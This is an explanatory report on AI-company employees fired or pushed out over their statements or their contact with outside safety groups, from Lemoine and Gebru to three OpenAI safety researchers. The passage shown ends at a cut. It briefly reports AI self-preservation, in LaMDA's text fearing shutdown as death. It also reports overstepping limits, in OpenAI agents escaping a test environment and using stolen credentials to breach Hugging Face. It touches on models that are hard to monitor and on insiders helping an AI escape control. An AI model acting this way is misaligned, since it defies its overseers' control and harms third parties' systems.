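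He first made the claim inside the company, in a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?" that he sent to executives in April 2022. It included extracts from his conversations with LaMDA. In one, LaMDA produced text about having a deep fear of being turned off, which would be "exactly like death" for it. Google's managers looked into the claim and rejected it, but they did not dismiss him for making it.

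According to The Washington Post, Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. The New York Times reported that he also gave a US senator's office documents which he said contained evidence of religious discrimination. On 6 June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy.

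Lemoine made his public statement after Google suspended him. On 11 June the Post published an article about his belief, and he posted a long transcript of conversations with LaMDA online. Google dismissed him on 22 July. It called his claims about LaMDA "wholly unfounded" and said that, despite long discussions with the company, he had chosen to "persistently violate clear employment and data security policies", including the need to protect product information.

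Lemoine never denied publishing the conversations. He wrote on Twitter that Google might call this sharing proprietary property, but "I call it sharing a discussion that I had with one of my coworkers." This assumes that LaMDA was a person, which was in dispute. If it was a product, he had published the output of an unreleased one. He also said that he had been raising an ethical concern that Google had failed to take seriously, and that he was taking legal advice after his dismissal.

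He could have stated his view without the transcript. Saying "I have worked with LaMDA and believe it is sentient" would have revealed almost nothing about how the system works, although it would have disclosed what an insider thought of an unreleased product. The transcript revealed more because it showed outsiders at length what LaMDA could do. But without it, readers could not have judged his claim and would probably have had little reason to pay attention.

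That June, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who had helped to reject Lemoine's claim, published an essay in The Economist arguing that neural networks were making strides towards consciousness. It included samples of his conversations with LaMDA, during which, he wrote, "I felt the ground shift under my feet." He kept his job, so Google did not object to every published conversation with LaMDA or to all talk of machine consciousness.

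Unlike Lemoine, Agüera y Arcas did not say that LaMDA was sentient, send documents to a senator or find the chatbot a lawyer. As a senior executive, he could also presumably get permission to publish. The comparison suggests that permission mattered a great deal to Google, which is consistent with the reason it gave. It does not show whether Google would have given Lemoine permission, but it is hard to imagine the company letting one of its engineers publish an article that called its product a person.

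Google's stated reason is credible because Lemoine had held his view for months with his managers' knowledge, and Google suspended him only after he took the dispute outside the company. But the publicity embarrassed Google because of what he believed, and no court has examined whether the company would have treated a less embarrassing leak as severely.

### Benjamin De Kraker, xAI

On 8 February 2025, De Kraker, who worked on xAI's Human Data team, posted a ranking of AI models for writing code and labelled it as his opinion. He put three OpenAI models, o1-pro, o1 and o3-mini, roughly level at the top. He ranked xAI's forthcoming model next, listed as "Grok 3 (expected, tbd)", followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and xAI's older Grok 2. He put Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro last but thought it might move up.

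xAI told him to delete the post or be fired, according to the resignation message reproduced in Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to* (2025). He refused, and resigned on 12 February. The company's reason, as he reported it, was that he had acknowledged the existence of Grok 3, which it considered confidential. De Kraker found this absurd. Musk had talked about the model repeatedly in public, and xAI had mentioned it on its own blog. Musk replied to the resignation post with "That's weird." xAI released Grok 3 less than a week later.

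De Kraker was plainly right that Grok 3's existence was not a secret. A better argument for xAI, though he did not report the company making it, is that an employee who ranks an unreleased model below three of a competitor's models may seem to be revealing what people inside the company expect of it. The word "expected" in his post encouraged that reading. He left it out when he described the post in his resignation message, where the entry became "Grok 3 (TBD)". He said he did not know how good the model would be.

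De Kraker suspected that xAI really objected to his not placing Grok 3 higher. This was a reasonable guess, but only a guess: he asked himself whether it was true and answered "Maybe" and then "Probably". Windows Central reports no statement from xAI except Musk's reply, which neither defended nor withdrew the ultimatum. Musk may not have known about the decision until he read about it on X.

De Kraker's job at xAI ended over an opinion about which software was best at coding, not about humanity's survival or machine consciousness. He resigned rather than being dismissed, but the resignation was hardly voluntary, since he had to choose between deleting a post and being fired. The company reportedly objected to the post on confidentiality grounds, though it disclosed very little. No such reason has come to light in the case of Druggan, whose posts were far more provocative.

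### Departures that look similar

Another xAI engineer, Sulaiman Ghori, left in early 2026 after appearing on the Relentless podcast. He had described "virtual employees", AI systems that xAI was building to do anything a person can do on a computer. Some apparently appeared on the company's organisation chart. Ghori said colleagues had messaged him to ask whether one of his subordinates was in that day, and the subordinate turned out to be an AI. He also said one person was rebuilding the company's main production systems with about 20 AI agents.

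The International Business Times UK headline *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* presents the interview as the cause of Ghori's departure. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human* reports only that he left days later. The timing suggests a connection, and Ghori revealed many operational details that xAI might want to keep private. He was largely enthusiastic about the work, so if xAI did force him out, it was probably for revealing those details rather than for his views.

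Other people say that xAI or OpenAI punished them for objections they raised internally. Devin Kim alleges in a California lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly told his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety while developing its Grok chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that the dismissal came shortly before he was due to present safety problems to the company's leaders. The alleged complaints were to managers about a product, not public statements about AI's future.

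OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026, citing alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned "adult" mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child exploitation (Tech Brew, 2026). Even if OpenAI fired her for those objections, they were about its product plans rather than AI's future. OpenAI also fired three researchers in 2026, but that case is one of the disputes over leaked information.

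The most famous earlier dispute at Google also falls outside this group, because it concerned a paper that was still unpublished and dealt with harms such as bias and energy use rather than a future in which AI replaces or kills people. Timnit Gebru, who led the ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, lost her job in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw the paper, which covered the risks of large language models, or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google said it was accepting her resignation. She said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

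Some rumoured dismissals never happened. In July 2025 Nikita Bier, the new head of product at X, joked that he had come home from an office "where AI researchers are building the Antichrist" to find his girlfriend watching *Love Island*. Later that day xAI's chatbot Grok began praising Hitler, which made the joke look much worse. Bier wrote that he shouldn't have posted it. Futurism's *AI Hitler Strikes Again* reported unconfirmed rumours that he had been fired, but he was still announcing new features for X months later.

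Resignations are easier to find than dismissals, because people who leave in protest usually want others to know why. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and urged colleagues there and elsewhere to rethink their work. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He said that neither company was acting responsibly.

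### Whether the cases form a pattern

The table lists the four departures that followed a public statement and for which there is at least some published account. Only Druggan's statement was about whether AI should replace humanity.

| Person and employer | Public statement | How the job ended | Employer's reported reason | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake Lemoine, Google | LaMDA is sentient, with a transcript as evidence | Dismissed in July 2022, after a suspension that preceded the public statement | Repeated breaches of employment and data security policies | Whether Google would have tolerated the claim without the transcript |
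| Benjamin De Kraker, xAI | A ranking of AI models for coding that included the unreleased Grok 3 | Resigned in February 2025 rather than delete the post | Grok 3's existence was confidential, according to De Kraker | Whether its low ranking was the real objection |
| Michael Druggan, xAI | AI can succeed humanity, and superintelligence is worth the risk | Left in mid-2025, probably dismissed | "Philosophical disagreements", in a comment attributed to Musk | Which posts xAI objected to, and whether it had other reasons |
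| Sulaiman Ghori, xAI | Details of xAI's "virtual employees" and internal engineering | Left in early 2026, days after a podcast interview | None known | Whether he resigned or xAI dismissed him |

Four cases cannot show how often AI companies punish opinions. That would require knowing how many employees state such views in public and what happens to the rest of them. Many people who warn of extinction keep their jobs. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic's head of alignment reposted his message, called him "correct", and said that staff really did believe AI could kill everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research had published his own concerns for humanity that same week. Both men were senior employees of the companies Coxon was accusing.

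Companies may tolerate the extinction-risk view and punish the succession view, but the only evidence of punishment is Druggan's badly documented departure. Druggan had also insulted a parent, and he worked for an unusually impulsive owner with a long-standing personal quarrel with the view. Any of these could explain what happened to him. Few employees at other companies have tested the matter by endorsing human replacement under their own names. The researcher who endorsed it to Vox's reporter in New York did so anonymously.

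Three of the four people worked at xAI, which may partly reflect how public the company's disputes are. Its staff and owner spend a lot of time on X, and the owner sometimes joins the discussion when an employee leaves. A start-up with ten employees could fire someone over a post without any reporter noticing, and a departing employee who signed a non-disparagement clause might never mention the dismissal.

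The record also leaves out people who comply with such demands. If De Kraker had deleted his ranking, he would probably have kept his job and nobody outside xAI would have heard about the ultimatum. Shane Jones of Microsoft took down his letter about DALL-E 3 when told to, and the public knows about the demand only because he later talked about it.

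## How can a dismissal over views be told apart from one over leaked information?

AI companies that dismiss outspoken safety researchers often accuse them of mishandling confidential information. The researchers often reply that this accusation hides the real reason. Sometimes both are partly right, because an employee may have broken a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less outspoken. So even proof of a breach does not show why the company dismissed the person.

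### Tests for pretext

A rule the company wrote before the dispute is better evidence of why an employee was dismissed than one it announced afterwards, if the rule covers what the employee did. Nearly every AI company forbids leaking secrets, but that alone doesn't settle whether a researcher may discuss an unpublished safety method with an outside expert the company has invited in.

A written reason given at the time of dismissal commits the employer to one account. If managers explain the dismissal only in conversation, the employer and the former employee can later disagree about what the managers said. The lack of a written reason is weak evidence of bad faith, though, because US employers generally don't have to explain a dismissal and their lawyers often advise them to say little.

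The most informative test is probably how the company treated other employees who did the same thing. If ten employees shared similar documents and the company dismissed only the one who had criticised its safety work, the leak looks like an excuse. But outsiders rarely hear about the nine who kept their jobs.

A dismissal soon after someone speaks out is suspicious, but when the company began investigating matters more. Google, for example, suspended Blake Lemoine after he went outside the company, not when he first called LaMDA sentient. If managers start reading an employee's messages only after the employee complains to the board, they may be looking for an excuse to fire them.

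A company that first blames a leak and later cites poor performance also gives people reason to doubt both explanations. Adding a detail to the original reason means little, because investigators do find new facts. Courts consider much the same evidence, but who has to prove what depends on the law under which the employee sues.

### The three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the Journal that the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

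The dismissals followed a security incident at OpenAI. In July the company disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records for six days. METR, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, and Balesni also worked on the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

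All three say that they never gave company secrets to outsiders, but that OpenAI gave them different explanations. Korbak wrote that the company's head of safety told him it no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, without details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

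In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI accused him on his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He invited OpenAI to write to the three fired employees with specific concerns and predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual".

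Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department never removed it after she asked. This explains how she could open the inbox, but not whether she opened it after the recruiting work ended, or why. Her case seems to be about looking at information, whereas the other two are about sharing it, and OpenAI's early use of the word "accessing" fits that.

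On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers. They wrote that talk about the dismissals inside and outside the company had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They also denied being the source for an article in The Information about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor. They mainly asked OpenAI to keep its models possible to monitor and to honour its promise to let outside evaluators in. They feared the company would use the dismissals to end METR's work or limit what auditors could see.

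Their warning describes a chilling effect, in which people stay silent because they fear being punished as others were. This can happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what to avoid. Their safest course is to stop talking to outside researchers altogether. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is what the three dismissed people said about their former colleagues.

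OpenAI replied on X the next day. It said that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026) and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

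More details of the alleged leak emerged later in October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had messaged Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, in self-deleting chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. Bloomberg had earlier reported that some of the allegedly leaked information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

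Someone leaking secrets would have good reason to use disappearing messages, but so would anyone who takes ordinary precautions with a phone, and AI safety researchers take more precautions than most people. Using them is therefore not evidence of what the messages said. If the researchers were innocent, automatic deletion also removed evidence that could have cleared them.

OpenAI's results on the tests are mixed. Its secrecy rules, including those in its January whistleblowing policy, existed beforehand, but it hasn't said publicly which rule each person broke. Korbak's job required him to discuss a sensitive incident with outsiders, so nobody can judge whether he went too far without knowing what he was allowed to tell them.

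OpenAI's public explanation has been fairly steady. On the first day, it blamed the three researchers' handling of sensitive information, as CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) records, and it did so again on 9 October. It then gave NPR more detail but no new reason, saying that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The larger discrepancy is between these public statements and Korbak and Balesni's account that OpenAI privately complained about their contact with safety groups. When Forlini asked, OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR.

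Korbak also says that OpenAI gave him nothing in writing. If the investigation was as thorough as the company claims, its investigators must have written something down, and OpenAI could privately give each person a list of charges. If Korbak is right that it didn't, that counts against OpenAI more than being reluctant to discuss former staff in public, which is normal for employers.

The timing could support either explanation. The dismissals came about a month after METR's report and less than three weeks after Sam Altman promised outside evaluators more access. Contact with outsiders had increased, which gave managers more to resent and employees more chances to break the rules. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spying because, according to Free Press Journal, one of its engineers had been arrested before the dismissals, accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

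Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of its other employees send disappearing messages to outside researchers. OpenAI seems to tolerate gloomy opinions, such as those its head of research published in September. Earlier in the year an OpenAI engineer posted, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* quotes that post and reports a resignation and a dismissal, but mentions no punishment for the engineer.

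OpenAI therefore probably did not dismiss the three simply for thinking AI dangerous. It is much harder to tell whether it dismissed them for a serious leak or for being too close to outside safety groups. The two explanations overlap, because a manager who distrusts those groups may see a leak in a conversation that another would consider routine.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, have since asked for answers in a letter of 29 October (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Its 11 sets of questions include what the three shared, with whom, and why that was a fireable offence. The lawmakers also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

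The lawmakers wrote, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. If either employee was among the three, the case for retaliation would be stronger, but the lawmakers did not say that either was.

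The lawmakers asked for a reply by 13 November, but neither they nor OpenAI appears to have published one. The letter is a request, so OpenAI can decline to answer. California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission have also opened inquiries into the company, but Nolan says these concern its cybersecurity and safety practices rather than the dismissals. None of the three researchers has announced a lawsuit. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators, and it has not announced any change to its rules on talking to them.

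### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had made a similar accusation in April 2024 against two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner belonged to its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI far more capable than people. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and, for a time, on safety. The Information broke the news of their firing in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*.

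Aschenbrenner told his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which the blogger thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was not protecting its model weights and research secrets well enough from spies, especially Chinese ones. He said he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and that human resources gave him an official warning for doing so and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

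By his account, OpenAI then went through his communications and questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. The leak it cited was a brainstorming document he had sent to outside researchers about six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, a timetable he said was already public as part of the Superalignment team's stated mission. The company also called him unforthcoming because he could not remember who had received the document.

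By his account, OpenAI also complained about an opinion he had expressed. He had told a think tank, and a friend in a private message, that AGI would probably become a government project, and OpenAI disliked his engaging on policy in this way. He said several dozen former colleagues had confirmed that such conversations were normal. If that is true, OpenAI punished him for something it let others do.

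His most damaging claim is that OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo. If that is true, the company turned a small breach into a dismissal because of an internal complaint. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied this in July 2024, telling The New York Times that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation". Neither side has published a record of the conversation.

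Aschenbrenner's dismissal may have had other causes. The Decoder, citing The Information, describes him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who joined the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Aschenbrenner had also refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign. Izmailov's dismissal modestly supports OpenAI's account, since he lost his job on the same charge and is not known to have complained to the board.

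OpenAI also fired Aschenbrenner just before he was due to receive his first equity, worth close to $1 million. thezvi finds the timing suspicious. However, OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed its exit papers, which he refused to do, so saving the money can't have been its only aim.

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, argued that year that staff had always been free to worry about AI in public, with "just one red line", which was sharing confidential information. Aschenbrenner's dismissal shows that this assurance is of limited use to employees if managers decide afterwards that an already public planning date was confidential.

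### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google did not accuse Timnit Gebru of leaking anything when she left in December 2020. Her departure is easier to judge than most because several of the emails became public. She and Google were in dispute over her unpublished paper on large language models, and her conditions for staying included being told who had reviewed it and how. She said she would work out a leaving date if Google refused. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, complaining that Google's diversity work achieved nothing and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about it.

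Google replied the next day that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Her manager's superior also justified this by saying that parts of her message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, focused more on the paper in his message to staff. He said that the authors had submitted it a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that it ignored relevant research.

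The two-week rule existed, but colleagues disputed that Google normally enforced it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature reviews. If Google applied a stricter standard to a paper that criticised its technology, the complaint about quality looks like a pretext.

The emails leave little doubt that Google ended Gebru's employment when it did because of things she had written. People still dispute whether she had resigned, and whether Google objected more to her criticism or to how she expressed it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised to staff for the effect of her departure and promised a review. Google finished the review in February 2021 and changed how it handled some departures, but did not publish the findings.

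Mitchell's dismissal that same month did involve information. She had publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In January, Axios reported that she had used an automated script to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked her account and said its security systems had detected the transfer of thousands of files from it to several external accounts. A month later it dismissed her, citing the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data.

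Google's explanation for firing Mitchell is stronger than OpenAI's was for firing Aschenbrenner. Google described specific conduct within days, kept to the same reason, and apparently learned that she had copied files from an automatic alarm rather than by searching for something to use against her. But she seems to have been gathering evidence for a complaint about Google, so the breach and her criticism were closely connected. Outsiders also don't know how many of the files concerned Gebru, or how Google treats less critical employees who copy as many.

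### Devin Kim

Unusually, Kim took his dispute with xAI to court. He joined in 2024 and later led development of research tools for Grok. He says he warned managers that neglecting safety would almost guarantee that xAI broke the law, by spreading discrimination or helping people make weapons of mass destruction.

Kim mainly blames Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who supervised him, rather than Elon Musk. According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management, Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored those instructions. Kim also alleges that Ba tried to avoid safety testing the European Union required for a model called Grok Code 1, and would rather have released a riskier model than one that performed worse. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports Kim's claim that Ba fired him without a clear explanation before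 the safety presentation Kim had planned for the week of 15 September 2025.

xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to reporters, and they have given no reason in public. There is therefore no stated reason to compare with the facts, and Kim's best evidence so far is the timing. Even that has a possible innocent explanation, since xAI laid off around 500 data workers the same month and may have been reorganising more widely.

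Kim filed the suit on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX was expected to list its shares and shortly after the Center for AI Safety named him its president. He may have wanted the publicity, but that doesn't make his allegations less likely to be true. He accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge, and seeks compensatory and punitive damages. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims yet.

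### Which documents would settle it

None of these seven people lost a job simply for publishing a forecast about AI's future. Gebru's paper was meant for publication and Mitchell had criticised Google in public. The other disputes are mainly about internal warnings or contact with outside experts.

| Person and employer | Speech at issue | Employer's stated reason | Documents that would help most |
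|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak, OpenAI | Contact with METR | Mishandling sensitive information | The terms of METR's access, and the messages to which OpenAI objected |
| Mikita Balesni, OpenAI | Contact with outside safety groups | Mishandling sensitive information | The materials he shared, before and after he removed sensitive details |
| Jasmine Wang, OpenAI | Being outspoken about safety, by her account | Mishandling sensitive information, apparently an executive's email | The inbox's access log and her request to the IT department |
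| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | A security memo to the board, and private talks with outsiders | Leaking | The document he shared, and notes of the dismissal meeting |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | An unpublished paper and an internal email | She had resigned, and her email was unfit for a manager | Google's internal review, and its handling of other late papers |
| Margaret Mitchell, Google | Criticism of how Google treated Gebru | Removing confidential files and private data | A list of the files, and records of similar cases |
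| Devin Kim, xAI | Internal warnings about Grok | None given publicly | Ba's messages about him before the planned presentation |

Employers hold most of these records and have little incentive to release them. Publishing an investigation could reveal secrets or invite a defamation claim, and if lawyers ran the investigation, the company can often keep their advice out of court. A researcher accused of leaking a document could best show that it was harmless by publishing it, but that might be another breach of confidentiality. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who sensibly had no firm opinion on the OpenAI dismissals because he did not know what information the employees had shared or with whom.

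Former employees can get some of the evidence even if the employer doesn't volunteer it. California gives them a right to see personnel records about their performance or any grievance concerning them, though these may not include everything the investigators wrote. A lawsuit can uncover much more, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Many disputes never reach that stage, because some employment contracts send them to private arbitration, and a settlement usually ends the search for documents and often requires silence about the terms. Unless it settles first, Kim's suit may show more clearly than any of the public statements how one AI company decided to dismiss a critic.

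## Why do companies restrict such statements, and why do some allow them?

Managers who restrict what staff say about AI's future worry that the public will mistake one worker's opinion for the company's, that customers, investors and regulators will lose trust, and that colleagues will object. They may also think that someone who doesn't mind whether humanity survives should not be building a technology that could end it. Yet in September 2026 Anthropic let two of its team leaders say openly that AI might kill everyone, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

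### Harm to the company's name

People judge companies by single employees. In the experiments reported in *Witnessing Incivility among Employees* (Porath, MacInnis and Folkes, 2010), participants who saw one worker being rude to another became angry and thought worse of the other staff and the whole company. Porath later described one of these experiments in the Harvard Business Review. Half the participants watched a supposed bank representative scold a colleague over a mistake. Of these, 20% said they would use the bank in future, compared with 80% of those who had not seen the scolding.

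That is a huge effect, but the experiment used a staged scene inside a business and measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. Reading a post about the distant future is different from witnessing such a scene. The experiment is more relevant to Michael Druggan's manner than to his philosophy, since he told a parent on X that it was selfish to want their child to live. There seems to be no published experiment on how an employer's reputation changes when a worker predicts or welcomes human extinction.

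People may also trust a researcher's post more than the company's own statements. Edelman, a public relations firm, has found in several of its annual trust surveys that people consider a company's technical experts more credible than its chief executive.

The usual remedy is for employees to state that they are speaking in a personal capacity. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written before he started, Carlsmith (2025) said that he had shown the essay to Anthropic's communications staff but was "speaking only for myself". This approach gives the company warning without making it responsible for the content. Readers may still wonder how freely employees write when communications staff read their drafts.

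Companies reasonably fear losing the support of customers and officials, but their staff are often not the cause. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 share prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The dispute began when the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic also told investors its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". The company's leaders chose these positions, so restricting what its engineers say would not remove the risk.

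Investors may even want to hear from staff. In *Crowdsourced Employer Reviews and Stock Returns*, Green, Huang and colleagues (2019) compared share prices with changes in companies' ratings on Glassdoor, a site where workers review their employers. Shares in companies with improving ratings went on to outperform those in companies with falling ratings by a little under 1% a month, and the effect came mostly from reviews by current employees. Those reviews were about managers and career prospects, not AI's future, but they suggest that staff know useful things that investors don't. If so, a company that silences its staff is partly protecting its share price by keeping that information from investors.

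Companies can also restrict a statement because colleagues object to it, even if no outsider sees it. In 2017 James Damore, a Google engineer, wrote an internal memo arguing that biological differences partly explain why fewer women work in technology. Google dismissed him days after it leaked. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff it was "offensive and not OK" to suggest that some colleagues had traits that made them less biologically suited to their work. On Blind, an app where tech workers talk anonymously, 56% of the 441 Google employees who answered a poll disagreed with the dismissal. Respondents chose to take part, so the poll is poor evidence of what most staff thought, but it does show that objections from colleagues can represent only one side of a disagreement among staff.

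Unlike Damore's memo, which was about the people he worked with, the AI succession view insults nobody in particular, although it must be unpleasant to work with someone who holds it. No colleague at xAI is publicly known to have complained about Druggan.

### Fitness for the work

Protecting a company's reputation and doubting an employee's fitness for the job are separate reasons to act on a statement. If xAI had learned of Druggan's opinion from a private conversation instead of from X, its reputation would not have been at risk, but if the opinion made him dangerous, he would have been just as dangerous. Conversely, if an excellent engineer makes a joke about extinction that millions of people take seriously, the company's reputation may suffer even though the engineer is perfectly fit for the job. The number of people who saw a post is therefore not evidence that its author is unfit,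 and a company that thinks a view makes someone unfit should worry just as much about employees who hold it and keep quiet.

The argument has some force. Staff at these companies decide how to test a model, whether a strange result matters, and who can copy the weights. If a model starts hiding what it is doing, the company needs its employees to be alarmed. Someone who would be content for AI to take over has less reason to be alarmed, and in the worst case might help the model. This is a serious concern with staff who run safety tests or guard the weights, but much less so with those who work on billing.

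A post is weak evidence that an employee would do any of this. If one employee in 1,000 would deliberately help an AI escape human control, and such people were 20 times as likely as their colleagues to post in favour of AI succession, someone who posts would still have only about a 2% chance of being a saboteur. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A 2% chance may be too high for a person with access to the weights, but for most jobs it is not much of a reason to dismiss someone.

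People also say things online that they would not act on. Druggan wrote that he would prefer humans and AI to coexist, and that superintelligence was worth the risk of extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, and his company is building the technology. They differ mainly in why they accept the risk. Druggan thought the new minds would be valuable enough to justify it, while Anthropic's leaders say that others would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. This moral difference is real but hard to see in a few sentences on X.

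US officials who grant security clearances face a similar problem. They weigh 13 kinds of evidence, from allegiance and foreign ties to debts and drug use, and are supposed to judge the whole person. An AI company could likewise look at whether an employee reports failures, respects limits on access and accepts checks by others. If it fires people for the post alone, others who share the view will hide it, and the company will know less about its staff.

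### How people judge a dismissal, and whether it spreads the statement

Public support for firing someone over their politics depends on which side they support. In July 2020 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the pollster YouGov asked 2,000 Americans about firing a business executive for a personal donation to a presidential campaign. Firing a Joe Biden donor had 22% support, and firing a Donald Trump donor had 31%. Among strong liberals, 50% would have fired the Trump donor, while 36% of strong conservatives would have fired the Biden donor.

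Most Americans opposed these dismissals, but the people who most disliked the candidate were far more willing to see a donor punished. No large party supports human replacement, so a company that dismissed someone for advocating it might meet less resistance than these figures suggest. But the survey was about donations by executives, and ordinary workers may attract more sympathy.

Punishment can also make people feel sorry for the offender. Sawaoka and Monin (2018), in *The Paradox of Viral Outrage*, showed 3,377 participants across six studies racist, sexist or unpatriotic posts followed by angry replies. Participants thought worse of the same angry commenter when many others had joined in, because they felt more sympathy for the person under attack. The studies didn't involve employers, but people may see a company that dismisses someone at the height of an online row as joining the pile-on.

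Dismissals and gag orders have repeatedly brought statements to the attention of people who would not otherwise have seen them. Few people outside the field would have cared how Benjamin De Kraker ranked AI models for coding if xAI had not told him to delete the ranking or be fired. Timnit Gebru's paper on language models was unpublished when Google ended her employment. Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 other people then signed a letter of protest, and the paper became one of the best known in its field. After an arbitrator barred Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her memoir of Facebook, it sold 60,000 copies in its first week.

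These cases are well known because the posts spread widely, so they can't show what usually happens. Other dismissed employees' posts may have drawn little attention. Leaving a company in protest doesn't guarantee an audience either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares two such departures. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million in two days.

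### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Jacob Coxon's resignation seven months later reached more than 100 million. Coxon, a 27-year-old pre-training researcher at Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the industry. He said OpenAI and Anthropic were both racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

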